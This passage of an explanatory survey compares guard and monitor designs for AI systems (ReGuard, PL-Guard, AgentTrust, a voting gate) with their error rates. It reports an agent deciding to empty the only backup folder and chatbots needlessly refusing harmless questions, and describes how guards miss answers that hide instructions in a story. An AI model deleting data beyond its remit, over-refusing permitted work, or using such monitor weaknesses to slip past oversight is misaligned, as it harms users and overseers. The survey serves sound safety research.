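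In a driving simulation where ReGuard did all the steering from text descriptions of the road, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A version given the exact positions failed in 13.2% of runs, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4%. ReGuard has only one billion parameters, so its special training clearly helped. But it still failed in nearly a fifth of runs, so it can't replace a verified brake as a fallback. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery failed.

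Pandya and colleagues also trained a guard that predicts only whether the *next* action will cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a car on a road can't do. Pairing it with a separately trained recovery model hardly increased the number of successful runs, because the guard often raised the alarm too late. The monitor has to intervene while its fallback can still correct the problem, as the pendulum's monitor does.

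In a third simulation, ReGuard could only advise another language model that played the driver. Its advice raised the share of successful runs from 44.9% to 64.2%. However, the researchers gave it the correct direction each time, so this mostly tested how persuasively it could word the advice. This training also requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly. An airline, for example, would need realistic simulated customers, including dishonest ones.

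### A model that supplies facts to a rule engine

The rover's monitor gets its facts from a laser scanner. A guard that applies rules to free text needs something to turn the text into facts, and a language model can do that. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, separate this step from the reasoning about policy. Developers first break the policy down into predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a conversation, such as "the response refuses the request". They then write rules that combine the predicates. The guard works in four steps:

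1. The chatbot drafts an answer.
2. A language model reads the question and the draft, and estimates how likely each predicate is to be true.
3. ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with probabilities, calculates how likely each rule's conclusion is.
4. If any rule against unsafe answers reaches a probability above 0.5, the software instructs the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. If none does but a rule against needless refusals is above 0.5, it instructs the chatbot to answer helpfully. Otherwise the draft stands.

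The second step works like an ordinary guard's choice between "unsafe" and "safe". If $q_T$ and $q_F$ are the model's probabilities for "True" and "False", the predicate's probability is

$$p = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}.$$

Suppose an answer is unsafe if it deals with a dangerous topic *and* gives instructions. In ProbLog this is

`unsafe :- dangerous_topic, gives_instructions.`

The comma means "and". If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "dangerous topic" and 0.3 to "gives instructions", and the two are independent, the rule yields $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. That is below 0.5, so the rule doesn't trigger.

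The result of 0.24 follows exactly from the two probabilities and the assumption of independence, but ProbLog can't detect an error in the probabilities themselves. Suppose the answer hides its instructions in a story, and the model puts the probability that it contains instructions at 0.3 when a careful reader would put it at 0.9. With 0.9, the rule would yield 0.72, and the guard would flag the answer.

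The independence assumption may also be wrong. Without it, if one statement has probability 0.8 and the other 0.3, the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. In *PL-Guard*, both probabilities come from the same model and the same text, so a phrase that causes an error on one predicate may well cause an error on the other.

The structure of the rules also affects the result. If a rule requires four independent conditions and the model assigns each a probability of 0.8, the rule's probability is only 0.41. If eight independent rules each have a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one applies is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Chatterji and colleagues prevent this accumulation by comparing only the highest rule probability with the threshold, so several weakly supported rules can't combine to trigger an objection.

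The formula for $p$ hides some of the model's uncertainty because it uses only the probabilities of "True" and "False". If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.02, "False" 0.01 and everything else 0.97, $p$ is 0.67, which suggests moderate confidence. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component output "unknown" when it can't interpret its input, so that the software doesn't treat a doubtful reading as a fact. A rule could then send the case to a person.

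### What separating facts from rules achieved

Chatterji and colleagues tested their guard on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound alarming. The same 14-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in every condition, and a different language model graded them.

| Method | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions answered | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
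| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12 |
| Policy in the chatbot's instructions | 33.2% | 0.0% | 15 |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33 |
| *PL-Guard* | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30 |

*PL-Guard* prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. A stricter judge might produce the same trade-off, so this result doesn't show that separate rules are better than a single judgement. Testing that would require comparing the two at the same rate of needless refusals. The policy also has a category for figurative language, which XSTest specifically tests, so the guard may do worse on ordinary traffic.

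Making the policy more detailed, by increasing it from 4 predicates to 16, cut the number of harmful questions the system answered from 4 to 1 out of 200. Increasing it to 24 predicates did not reduce the number further.

The separation makes errors easier to trace. The chatbot had refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, for example. The model gave "refuses" 0.867 and "harmless context" 0.621, the rule against needless refusals came to about 0.54, and the software told the chatbot to answer. In another case, a user wanted someone else's official record. The model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.06, so the guard let the answer through. The rules had worked correctly, and the researchers could see that they needed predicates about other people's records and the user's authority to get them. They could add these without retraining anything. (The answer only directed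 the user to the government office responsible, so it was arguably harmless anyway.)

In its last step, *PL-Guard* gives the chatbot an instruction instead of blocking anything itself, and the chatbot may follow that instruction only partly. An operator who wants a firm block would have to replace the chatbot's draft with a fixed message.

Rules can limit the damage from a model's mistake if they get most of their facts from a database. Before the simulated airline cancels an insured ticket, code can look up the insurance and the flights, so a model only has to decide whether "my doctor would rather I didn't fly" is a health reason. If the model is wrong, the airline may cancel an insured ticket for a reason that doesn't qualify. But the rules will still prevent it from cancelling a partly used ticket, as long as the database is right.

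### When a model writes or selects the rules

In some systems, a model also selects the rules or plans how to check them. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes a guard that takes a safety request, plans how to check it, then writes and runs the code. Its developers report accuracies above 98% on a test of access to medical records and above 83% on a test of web agents. *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a guard that extracts facts from an agent's output, retrieves the relevant rules, generates code to check them and combines the results into a probability. In NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit, developers write fixed conversation flows in a language called Colang, but a language model typically matches each message to a flow.

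Hong and colleagues argue that all three remain probabilistic, because a model generates, triggers or executes the rules. A perfect rule about refunds gives no protection if the model classifies a refund request as a "general enquiry". Errors can also build up across steps. Suppose a model retrieves the right rule 98% of the time, extracts the right facts 95% of the time and writes correct code 99% of the time. If these errors are independent, all three steps succeed only about 92% of the time, even though the code runs deterministically.

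The argument is weaker for rules that a model writes once, before the guard goes into service. After someone has reviewed and finalized the code, `user == ticket.user` behaves the same whoever wrote it. The rule may still be wrong, but so may a programmer's, and the airline can test both the same way. The airline can't review code that a model writes for each request.

Deterministic code can also enforce a learned model's verdict. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe an agent that has to free up disk space and decides to empty a folder named "active", which holds the only usable backups. The agent has permission and the command is well formed, so ordinary policy rules let it through. He and Yu have a panel of language models vote on each change, and a gate carries it out only if it has enough valid signed votes. The gate can't check whether the panel is right, so a change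 approved by mistake still goes through. On invented test scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model, and added a median delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds. The figures leave out scenarios that the researchers classed as ambiguous, which are probably the hardest.

### Rules first, a model for the rest

A guard can also use the model only for cases that rules can't settle. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tried to identify these cases, and divided dangerous agent actions into lexical and semantic threats. Lexical threats contain a recognisable sign of danger, such as a command that erases an entire disk. Semantic threats look like legitimate actions. For example, an agent can use the same command to read a stored password whether it is fixing a fault or helping a thief.

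Yang's system can allow an action, allow it with a warning, send it to a person or block it. Rules check each action first, and a language model then judges the actions that the rules haven't settled. The model can make a verdict stricter, but only if its confidence is above a threshold. In the table, a false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, and a miss is a dangerous action that the system allows, with or without a warning.

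| System | Familiar kinds of action (630): false alarms | Misses | Unfamiliar actions (189): false alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 2.1% | 6.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules plus an extra set for cloud systems | – | – | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1% | 0.9% | – | – |

On familiar actions, the combination gave exactly the right verdict 98.3% of the time, better than the rules or any model alone. On unfamiliar ones, the rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%, while the three strongest models scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The combination was right about 78% of the time, less often than those models alone, because the rules came first and the model could only make verdicts stricter, so it couldn't remove the rules' false alarms. Yang therefore recommends letting the model lead when the traffic differs from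 what the rules were written for, though an operator would first have to notice the difference.

Yang wrote the extra cloud rules to test whether more effort could close the gap. They raised accuracy on the unfamiliar actions from 48% to 56%, but left it unchanged for databases, software packages and monitoring. Yang concludes that no number of rules can handle semantic threats. His results don't fully support this, because accuracy rose from 52% to 65% for outgoing network traffic and from 36% to 48% for automated software builds, which he also classes as semantic. The 189 actions are split across eight categories, an average of only about 24 each, and one person wrote all the extra rules.

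The argument also conflates a lack of evidence with the difficulty of turning evidence into a rule. A model that reads only the command can't distinguish identical commands, just as it can't distinguish the owner from the impostor in the airline example when both write the same message. It does better if it also sees what the user asked for. A rule could sometimes use the same information, for instance by allowing access to a password only while that system has an open fault report. The model is then needed for cases where the evidence exists but nobody can reduce it to a rule. These cases may be fairly few for an agent with a narrow job like the airline's, where rules can enforce most requirements.

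This division of labour can leave some threats with only one layer of protection. If only the model can recognise a semantic threat, the system's miss rate for that threat is the same as the model's, and the rules can't serve as a possibly perfect second channel.

The system can also learn from the model's verdicts. It turns clear-cut ones into new rules and stores harder ones as examples for the model to use. In a replay of recorded verdicts, the share of actions that needed the model fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the cases that rules couldn't settle rose from 71% to 80%. Storing all of the model's own verdicts hardly helped, because many were wrong. The system keeps an example only if two models agree on it, which raised the share of correct examples from 70% to 97%. Both models were Anthropic's, so the stored examples may still contain errors that the models share.

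Yang reports that the system never blocked a harmless action outright in any test, including a replay of 45,000 actions. It could still interrupt harmless work by sending an action to a person for review. The tests used curated actions rather than live traffic, and Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand for each provider's models. A company that changed its model would have to set the thresholds again.

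### Coverage, guarantees and cost

The table compares the three designs and adds ReGuard, which has a learned model in both the monitor and the fallback.

| Design | Harms it can cover | What it guarantees | Cost of each check | Work for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified gate and fallback (Simplex, shields) | Those that someone can define in measurable terms | No violation, if the sensors, timing and model of the system are right | Under half a microsecond to calculate the pendulum's limit | An accurate model of the system, a safe fallback and isolated software |
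| Learned facts, exact rules (*PL-Guard*) | Those that developers can break down into questions a model can answer | Correct reasoning from the facts supplied | 16 questions to a model, then a rewritten answer | Predicates and rules for each policy, with a check on how well the model answers |
| Rules first, then a model (*AgentTrust*) | Known danger signs, plus whatever the model recognises | Only what the rules cover | A model call for about half of the actions | 170 rules at the start, with more as new threats appear |
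| Learned monitor and fallback (ReGuard) | Those that a simulator can reproduce | None | A small model's prediction for each action | A realistic simulator and a measure of failure |

The computation figures come from research prototypes on different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful. A calculation on four numbers will always take far less computation than running a language model on a conversation. The simpler check is possible only because engineers had already worked out which states of the pendulum are safe.
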